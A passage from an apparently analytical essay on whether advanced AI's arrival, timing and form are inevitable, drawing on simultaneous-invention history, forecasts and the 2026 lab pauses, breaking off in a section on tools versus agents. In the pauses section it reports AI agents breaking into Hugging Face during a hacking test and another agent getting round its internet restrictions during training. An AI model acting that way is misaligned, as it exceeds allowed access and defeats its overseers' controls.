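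Barnett and colleagues take three of their examples of simultaneous invention from the industrial age. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Bell and Gray made their telephone filings within hours of each other on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues put Bell's filing fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, while Kelly, in *What Technology Wants*, has Gray three hours ahead.

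Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, money, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

This is much better evidence of independent invention than anything in the industrial record, because the two societies had no contact. But the similarities are mostly in things that the first cities already had. The Spaniards also had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them. Spain had also borrowed some of its technology. The number zero, which Barnett and colleagues count among the similarities, reached Europe from India through the Islamic world. Ogburn thought that borrowing was far more common than invention,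 and that the wheel had very probably been invented only once.

### From two inventors to inevitability

The argument from simultaneous invention starts from the claim that an invention does not depend on any one person. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process, and aluminium would have been delayed only by the gap between their discoveries. These gaps can be short. Kelly cites a study of American patent disputes by the economist Adam Jaffe, in which both parties had a working model within six months of each other in 45 per cent of cases and within a year in 70 per cent.

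Inferring inevitability from Hall's case requires two more assumptions. The first is that inventions with a single known inventor also had a rival close behind, who stopped on hearing that someone else had succeeded. The second is that whatever the inventors relied on, such as electric current and a knowledge of chemistry in Hall's case, would have been there anyway. Simonton's statistics bear on the first assumption, and Mokyr's history bears on the second.

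### Does chance produce the same pattern?

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases, according to Kelly, and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events make when there are many chances for them to happen. Suppose many people work on a problem and each has a small chance of solving it before news of a solution spreads. If the average number of solvers is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ solvers is

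$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

A list of multiples leaves out the problems that nobody solves and those that only one person solves. We can still use the model to estimate how many there are, because its ratio of triples to doubles is $\mu/3$. Ogburn and Thomas's list has about 91 entries with two names and 34 with three, though some entries are ambiguous. These counts give a $\mu$ of about 1.12.

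| Independent discoverers | Entries on the 1922 list | Poisson model with mean 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot appear | 145 |
| One | Left out | 162 |
| Two | 91 | 91 |
| Three | 34 | 34 |
| Four | 10 | 10 |
| Five or more | 13 | 3 |

The model matches the doubles and triples because its mean was estimated from them, and it also predicts the fours correctly. Kelly concludes that who found what was essentially random, which fits the view that inventors are interchangeable. But the upper rows count against inevitability. On this model, nobody solves about a third of the problems in the period it covers, and fewer than half of the solved problems have a second solver. If discoveries came almost automatically once the conditions were right, the mean $\mu$ would be large. With a mean of five, fewer than 1 per cent of discoveries would go unmade, and triples would be more common than doubles.

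A more ordinary explanation for the small mean is that news of the first success soon ends the search. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard noted in 1949 that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing that others had started on them. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how many of the missing discoveries people would have made later. Simonton came to regard chance as the primary cause of scientific discovery, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or constraining it.

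The bottom row is a problem for the model, which predicts three entries with five or more names when there are 13. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) finds the same excess on a larger scale. It treats papers as multiples when each independently replaces the same older paper in later citations. In this and three other collections, including Merton's and Simonton's, the counts follow a power law, with far more discoveries with many separate discoverers than a Poisson curve predicts. The paper concludes that multiples are not independent events, but that they still support the "structural inevitability" of science. The excess might also arise without any contact between discoverers, if some problems attract many more people than others. Losing one person would then have very little effect on whether the popular problems were solved, but a much larger effect on the rest.

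### What the lists leave out

Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because nobody compiled them from a full count of discoveries. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that come closer to one. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. If the projects were on average half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, independent teams overlapped on 2.9 per cent of proteins. For American patents, there was about one ruling on rival claims to the same invention for every 4,700 patents (1,329 rulings against some 6.3 million patents). Jaffe's short gaps come from these rare disputes.

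Clancy then estimates that if someone drops an idea, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. This assumes that a project takes a year and that the chance of another person publishing the idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, whatever the idea. He thinks independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people already know will be important, which is a large exception if the subject is AI. The patent figure also misses inventors who found the earlier patent and gave up.

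The standards for calling two discoveries the same are often loose. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. They also list five discoverers of the conservation of energy in the 1840s, though *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) questions whether that was one simultaneous discovery. But some multiple discoveries meet stricter standards. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result by the same method, and by that rule the mathematics of branching processes, which describes how family names die out and how chain reactions grow, was still rediscovered half a dozen times within about a century.

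Supposedly independent inventors may also have been in contact. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes half-formed ideas spreading through a scientific community as gossip until they reach someone ready to act on them. Ogburn and Thomas credit five men with the use of ether as an anaesthetic. One of them, the surgeon Robert Liston, operated with it in London in December 1846 after hearing of William Morton's demonstration in Boston. Darwin and Wallace were further apart, but both had read the same book by Malthus.

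Wars are a better test because they cut scientific communities off from each other. During the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. He then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

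Kelly reports that the physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in the wartime race for atomic energy, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, worked out the same formula for a chain reaction while secrecy kept them apart. The teams had started from the same published physics and wanted the same thing. Mathematicians in Moscow and at Harvard also shared much knowledge, but nothing directed them to the same questions. The contrast supports Merton's condition that many investigators must turn to the problem.

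### Mokyr's three levels of contingency

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, accepts that an individual inventor such as Edison is usually replaceable but thinks this answers the wrong question. People who invent the same thing at the same time work from roughly the same knowledge, so he asks whether anyone would have invented the light bulb if the Western world had never discovered electricity. His answer is basically no.

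He makes the point with conditional probabilities. Let $S$ be the useful knowledge that a technique $\lambda$ depends on, and $\bar S$ its absence. Then

$$P(\lambda)=P(\lambda\mid S)\,P(S)+P(\lambda\mid \bar S)\,P(\bar S)$$

Simultaneous inventions are evidence that $P(\lambda\mid S)$, the probability of a technique being invented given the necessary knowledge, is high. They are not evidence about $P(S)$, the probability of that knowledge arising. If $P(\lambda\mid S)$ were 0.95, $P(S)$ were 0.1 and the technique were impossible without the knowledge, $P(\lambda)$ would be under 10 per cent. We would still see several inventors whenever the knowledge existed. Knowledge also builds on earlier knowledge. Mokyr calculates that a chain of ten steps, each 95 per cent likely given the one before, has only a 60 per cent chance of completion.

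Technology could therefore have turned out differently at three levels:

- **Knowledge.** People may never learn the regularity of nature that a technique exploits. The Chinese understood magnetism well enough to build compasses and to know that the needle doesn't point exactly north, but the link between magnetism and electricity seems to have escaped them. Hans Christian Oersted found it in 1819, using a battery that had existed for about twenty years, and Mokyr thinks that what followed was close to inevitable. Without Oersted, inventors might have perfected a telegraph that worked by chemical effects. Without the battery, the semaphore towers that carried messages across France might have become the normal means of long-distance communication.
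- **Conversion into technique.** People may have the knowledge and not use it. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that laughing gas might be used in surgery. Surgeons used neither until the 1840s, although the need could hardly have been plainer. Mokyr thinks anaesthesia could have come a century earlier.
- **Selection among techniques.** A society may have a technique and reject it, as Islamic countries did with printing for centuries. Or it may have several that work. By the end of the First World War there were three ways to transmit continuous radio waves, and Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why the vacuum tube had to win. (Early advantages of this kind can also lock a design in.)

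Anaesthesia is an awkward case for the view that a cluster of inventors is a sign that the time was ripe. Ogburn and Thomas list five names for it within four years. By Mokyr's account it had been possible for much longer, and the inventors of the 1840s cannot have shared a new understanding of ether, since none of them knew how it worked.

Optics is his best case for the role of knowledge. Chinese scholars experimented with lenses, but without Greek geometry they didn't get as far as spectacles or microscopes. When Jesuits brought applied optics to China in the seventeenth century, Chinese craftsmen were soon making microscopes and searchlights, so they had the skill and presumably the interest but had lacked the theory.

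How much of this one accepts depends on whether the laws of nature are there to be discovered, as America was in 1492, or whether another civilisation might have understood nature in a different way that also worked. Mokyr leaves this question open. If the laws are there to be discovered, a society with enough time might reach them by another route. He concedes that nobody can know what Chinese science would have become if the West had left it alone. His comparison shows only what China had not found by a certain date, which is weak evidence that it never would have.

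Most of the contingent discoveries that AI depends on have already been made. People all over the world can read about electricity, transistors and the theory of computation. Mokyr himself says that if we reran the history of techniques but kept the same knowledge, technology would differ in detail but not in essence. His argument about contingency still applies to any undiscovered knowledge that advanced AI may need.

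### Clancy's middle position

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what technology would look like in a parallel universe where history took a different course soon after our species evolved. He expects that the timing, sequence and details would differ considerably, but that the major technological paradigms would eventually appear in one way or another. He limits the question to societies in which technological improvement has become normal, a condition he calls "hardly a given". On that point his view is close to Mokyr's.

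He argues for contingency from the number of possible technologies. New inventions often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 100 components there are 161,700 different sets of three, and with 1,000 there are about 166 million. Inventors search these combinations haphazardly and never see most of them. A few of the ideas they do find get an early lead, often by accident, and that lead attracts the money and effort that keep them ahead.

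He gives three reasons to doubt that any small change would have sent technology somewhere alien. Useful combinations may be a very small fraction of all possible ones, so that searchers who start in different places end up near each other, as seems to happen in biology. There are probably many paths to the same few regularities of nature. And human inventors can look ahead, whereas evolution proceeds one mutation at a time.

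Clancy presents the conclusion as a suspicion, and weighing these arguments is a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured how small the useful part of the space is. The position fits the better evidence, because the six wartime teams agreed on the formula but differed over how to write it, what to assume and whether it was worth using. It also leaves more room for policy than "eventually" might suggest, because a technology that arrives sixty years later, after a different set of other inventions, would enter a very different world.

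### The two years before GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues apply the historical pattern to large language models. They write that the computing power for a GPT-4-level model became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later. They infer the 2020 date from Nvidia's revenue but don't show the calculation.

A rough check supports them. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, but outside estimates put it at about $2\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for three months. Nvidia began selling the A100 in May 2020. Its eight-chip server had a list price of \$199,000, so 25,000 chips would have cost about \$620 million, or 9 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2021. One determined buyer could probably have bought that many by early 2021. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

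But the date when the computing power became available depends on how much we assume a buyer would spend. Nvidia's previous chip, on sale since 2017, had about 40 per cent of the A100's peak speed, and some 60,000 of them could in principle have done the same work before 2020. That would have cost far more than anyone was then willing to pay for a language model.

The short, two-year lag was the result of a choice. The design that GPT-4 builds on had been public since 2017, and in 2020 GPT-3 had shown what a larger version could do. OpenAI then decided to spend a very large sum on another big increase. A firm that regularly trains the largest model it can afford will always have a short lag, because it chooses projects that have just become affordable. GPT-4 therefore shows that one firm was willing to spend at the limit, but not that some firm had to. A single successful case also can't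 show how many feasible projects nobody funded. Ether anaesthesia, for example, was possible and cheap long before anyone used it.

A better test is how long the next firm took to match GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it presented as at least equal to GPT-4, in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The two were not independent inventions, so they are not a clear case of a multiple. GPT-4 built on a design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and Google had seen ChatGPT succeed for a year before it announced Gemini. We can't tell how soon Google would have built such a model if OpenAI had never existed. A few more years seems likelier than a few decades, given how many people already had the knowledge and the chips.

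### Which of the four claims multiples support

The history of simultaneous invention moderately supports the claim that AI's arrival is inevitable. When the necessary knowledge exists and many people want the result, losing one inventor seldom prevents the invention. Today's AI fits these conditions well. But if advanced AI needs an idea that nobody has had, this history can't show that someone will have it.

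Multiples give much narrower support to the timing claim. They suggest that removing one inventor, or even one company, usually moves the date by months or a few years. They don't show that the date would move as little if something affected all the inventors at once, such as a ban or a collapse in funding. Merton's own condition was that many investigators should be working on the problem, and a ban would be intended to change that.

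The evidence mostly counts against the claim that AI's form is inevitable. Kelly counts 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. They shared only the general idea of a lamp that glows when current passes through it, and differed over the filament, wiring, voltage and base. The features people care about most in AI are closer to these design details than to the general idea.

Simultaneous inventions are evidence against the idea that it is inevitable who controls a technology. If several people could have made an invention, the invention doesn't determine who will own it. Bell's patent, rather than Gray's claim, became the foundation of a company that dominated American telephones for about a century.

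## How far can the date be moved?

The loss of one inventor, or even one firm, seldom delays an invention by more than a few years. Firms and governments acting together could delay one for much longer. We can't infer how much longer from a forecast of when advanced AI is likely to arrive, because the forecast could prove accurate even if people could have changed the date.

### What forecasters take for granted

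The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, clarified in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group had earlier implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but it now admits that it hadn't thought much about them and that some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Its dates are therefore estimates of how soon AI might arrive if nobody slowed it down, and they aren't evidence that slowing it down is impossible.

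The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. That is much narrower than advanced AI. The group's simplest method starts from the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up software engineers today, and assumes that $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months. If the milestone needs a speed-up of $u_{AC}$, the wait is

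$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up at the milestone at 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. If today's speed-up is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the date moves to the spring of 2030. If today's speed-up is 2 but firms slow down enough to stretch the doubling time to ten months, the date moves to early 2030. Halving the pace would therefore delay the milestone about as much as starting from his lowest value for today's speed-up.

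Other forecasters predict different events under different conditions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that computing power and methods keep improving at current rates. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus try to predict what will actually happen, including any slowdowns. The table also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's median and two forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which was written before the group decided what condition its forecasts would assume.

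| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Median date | What the date takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear at the time |
| Eli Lifland, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear at the time |
| Metaculus users, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Nothing |
| METR, February | AI does over 99 per cent of AI research and development | Late 2032 | Current rates of progress continue |
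| Metaculus users, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | Nothing |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The dates differ by 22 years partly because they are for different events. A company could have an Automated Coder long before an AI could match lawyers and doctors. It is a mistake to quote 2028 as the year when AGI "will" arrive, because that forecast is conditional and is for an event other than AGI.

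The forecasters are also very unsure. Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. If one appeared in 2031, nobody could tell from the date alone whether a slowdown had delayed it or it had been hard to build.

### What sets the pace

Progress depends on computing power, the money to pay for it, research labour, and AI's own contribution to research. The AI Futures Project uses a simple relationship between computing power and better methods. Let $E$ be a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and let $K$ be the computing power that goes into training the system. Then

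$$E(t)=E_0+a\,\log_{10}\frac{K_t}{K_0}+b\,t$$

Each tenfold increase in computing adds $a$ points, and better methods add $b$ points a year. The group puts the current total at about 15 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that half comes from each source. If governments froze the size of training runs, progress would fall to 7.5 points a year, and what now takes two years would take four. To stop progress altogether, governments would also have to stop researchers from finding better methods. In practice, a limit on all AI computing would slow that work too, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

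Different people control each input. A few firms design and make the advanced chips, and governments can restrict exports or refuse permission for data centres. AI companies and their investors decide how much to spend, and they have a strong incentive to continue because the leading company's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Managers can move researchers to other work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

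AI's own contribution to AI research is changing fastest. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At that rate, a firm that stopped using AI in its research would progress at roughly half speed, while one that changed nothing might keep accelerating.

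In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom suspects that the date when AGI becomes technically possible is hard to move by much. It depends on how difficult AGI is to build and on investment, which intense competition drives. The difficulty is fixed, but investors can choose how much to invest. Competition puts an investor who holds back alone at a disadvantage, which would be much smaller if the others held back too.

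### Slowing a few very expensive firms

Borretti argues that AI can be slowed because few researchers can advance the frontier, so few that they keep moving between the same companies. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and which even North Korea managed to build. He also points out that rich countries regulate house-building heavily, and concludes that they could regulate superintelligence if they wanted to.

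The spending supports him. Tom's Hardware reported this year that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI share pays for serving customers. Still, data centres on this scale need so much land, electricity and so many chips that their owners can't hide them.

One reply is that training gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. Regulators might soon have to watch fifty firms instead of five. But the estimate applies to levels of performance that someone has already reached.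 Nobody has yet built advanced AI, and the first firm to do so will probably spend a great deal. Falling costs therefore weaken a ban imposed after advanced AI exists much more than one imposed before.

Another reply is that someone else will carry on. Suppose the leading developer stops for $d$ months, and the nearest rival that doesn't stop is $g$ months behind. The first arrival then slips by

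$$\min(d,g)$$

If one firm stops for two years but its rival is three months behind, the date moves by only three months. If every American firm stopped, $g$ would be the American lead over China. That lead is about four months on the Epoch index, but the AI Futures Project thinks the true gap is larger, since a four-month gap would imply that China already has a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The formula also assumes that followers could keep up their pace without a leader. But they learn from the leaders' papers and products, so the real delay would probably be longer than $g$.

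People who want a slowdown disagree about this gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to take part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than most people assume, especially if the question is whether China would then push the frontier forward by itself.

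Borretti's point that few parties would have to agree still holds after these replies, but one firm's agreement isn't enough. He may also be mistaken about which party is hardest to persuade. He writes that the companies have little political power to resist regulation, yet in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed a call to slow down. President Trump refused, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

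### The pauses of 2026

Several firms slowed down slightly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models OpenAI meant to release. In September another agent got round its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

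Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had also postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

| Firm | What it stopped or postponed | Length | What it delayed |
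|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months, February to June | Release |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks in August | Training |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Training |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Part of training |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September; no published end | Training |
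| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Release |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Start of training |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve | Release |

Holding back a release doesn't slow the frontier much if the firm keeps using the model internally, and it may even free chips for research. The delays to training are better evidence that the date can move. OpenAI's September pause could be the largest, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported on 1 December that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force. Anthropic has stated a minimum length for its delay and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not ready by January. Its smaller research projects continue in the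 meantime.

Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still argues that the firm postponed something, because the firm also reported the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November.

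All known delays to training lasted weeks or, at most, a few months. They show that a leading firm can choose to go slower and survive, but not that the whole industry would accept a delay of years. The firms acted after becoming alarmed about their own systems, a motive that might fade or grow.

### "An extra year or two"

Amodei wants a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that developers could make models much safer if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The idea takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter he links to. He wants developers to take enough time to align their models (make them act as people intend) and secure them, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he is not asking for a halt.

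He proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

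Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models do show researchers what can go wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no values for the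 thresholds.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

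Even these totals are probably too high, unless the agency extended the waits, because useful work could continue during them. A company could keep using its previous model for research, so it would lose only the extra help the new one would have given. It could also schedule safety tests and routine work for those weeks.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The industry would relax these limits as safety techniques improved. OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce them. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores.

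Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. All three are reasons for not wanting a pause. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it shows only that some countries might not join one. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei thinks the date can't be moved by more than a few years or only that it shouldn't be.

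### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would only store up progress, because chips and ideas would accumulate while training stopped and firms would use them all at once when it resumed. This stored-up capacity is called an overhang.

Suppose every firm stops training frontier models for $D$ years. Let $r$ be the normal rate of progress, and $\varphi$ the share of it that continues in the background as factories make chips and researchers improve methods. When training resumes, capability jumps by $\varphi rD$, and the lasting delay is

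$$(1-\varphi)D$$

If capability normally rises by 15 index points a year and $\varphi$ is 0.7, a one-year pause would end with a jump of 10.5 points, and the lasting delay would be less than four months. If $\varphi$ is one, the pause would cause no lasting delay, and people would face a whole year's progress in one step without the chance to learn from the models in between.

$\varphi$ can be high only if investors keep buying chips that firms are not allowed to use for larger models, and researchers find better methods without testing them at full scale. Firms must also be able to put all the extra chips to work quickly, and the pause must cover only training.

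Each condition is doubtful if the pause is long. If models stopped improving, revenue would probably grow more slowly, and investors would order fewer chips. Researchers would go without the help of better models, which now matters a great deal if METR's finding about Anthropic is right. Engineers usually discover new problems when they enlarge a training run, so a very large jump might take them many months. Governments could also limit the production of chips, or require firms to resume in small steps.

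Over a short delay, $\varphi$ may be close to one. Anthropic keeps its chips between November and January and continues its small-scale research, so its next model may be less than six weeks late. The firm says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even if capability catches up completely, as long as the safety work is not undone.

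Nobody has tested the overhang argument at the relevant scale, because the pauses of 2026 were short and different firms paused at different times. The overhang is a good reason to doubt that a ban on large training runs would delay AI by as long as the ban lasted, and to design the end of a pause carefully. It would be a decisive objection only if $\varphi$ stayed near one for years.

### Why a later date could matter

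Postponing advanced AI may be worthwhile even if it is certain to arrive. In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to see why. He draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at any time is how well things are going, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. People can shift the curve in time without altering its shape, or change its shape, for example by making every later century better.

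Let $v(t)$ be the height of the curve and $\tau$ the time when humanity's story ends. A pure delay of $D$ years adds $D$ more years at today's level, $v(0)$, and removes the last $D$ years before the end. It changes the total by

$$D\,v(0)-\int_{\tau-D}^{\tau}v(t)\,dt$$

Suppose humanity would last another 10,000 years, all about equally good once advanced AI exists. A one-year delay would then lose at most one part in 10,000 of the total value. If the delay also cut the chance of a catastrophe that ended humanity by one percentage point, it would gain about one part in 100, a hundred times as much. These figures are invented, but the gain would be much larger than the loss over a wide range of figures. The gain depends entirely on what people do with the year. If they learn nothing and change nothing, they will face the same risk a year later.

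Bostrom reaches very different numbers because he considers only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if the launch goes well. Launching at once would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is above about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

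He then supposes that the risk falls as safety research advances. Let $p$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, $m_0$ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after it. His assumptions imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$-\frac{dp}{dt}>m_0(1-p)-m_1$$

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, a risk of 20 per cent would have to fall by at least 1.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

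| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | About 4 years |
| 90% | Under 2 years |

Very slow safety work makes waiting useless, and very fast work soon finishes the job, so the longest delays come in between.

The death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates the early losses from waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than 1 in 130 people die each year, because most people are not old. At that lower rate, a risk of 20 per cent would have to fall by only about half a percentage point a year to justify a short wait. Bostrom's simplification therefore favours an earlier launch than his own evaluative standard requires.

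Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the real system. So in many of his scenarios it is best to move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This fits Amodei's complaint about 2023, but Bostrom goes further in sometimes favoring speeding up at first. The plan would be dangerous if competition made the later pause impossible, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

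In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström also attacks Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whose support for haste he finds abhorrent. Bostrom himself says, in a preface to an online copy, that he left out the perspective that gives priority to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin), and that anyone choosing the best date would have to include it. Counting future generations, as Ord's curve does, would favour more patience.

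Even among people alive today, the best date differs. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or very poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose by taking the risk and are less likely to survive the wait. So people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how long to delay.

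## Is the technical form of AI fixed in advance?

People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about what it will be like. The claim about form is partly about autonomy (how much a system does without asking anyone) and partly about design (how engineers build it). These can vary separately. The same chess program can play its own moves or advise a human player, and two programs that play their own moves may choose them in different ways.

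### Why agents might replace tools

An AI tool works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it, while an AI agent acts on its own answer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent that made the same calculation would drive the car. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that even very capable AI would probably be built as a tool.

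Barnett and colleagues expect the opposite. They grant that AI will assist workers at first, because its abilities are limited, but they think agents will replace workers in the long run. Their example is cleaning rooms. An engineer could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or could build a robot that cleans the room alone. If the arm doubles a cleaner's speed, cleaning a thousand rooms takes as much labour as five hundred did before, and every room still needs a person in it. With robots, the only limit is how many the firm can build. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and that companies that ignore it will struggle. The argument seems even stronger for intellectual work, because a firm has to build each robot but can copy software and pay only for the chips that run it.

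The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains the economic pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule about how far a process can speed up when one step stays slow. Suppose a person's step takes a fraction $h$ of the time that a job takes today, and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. The whole job then speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

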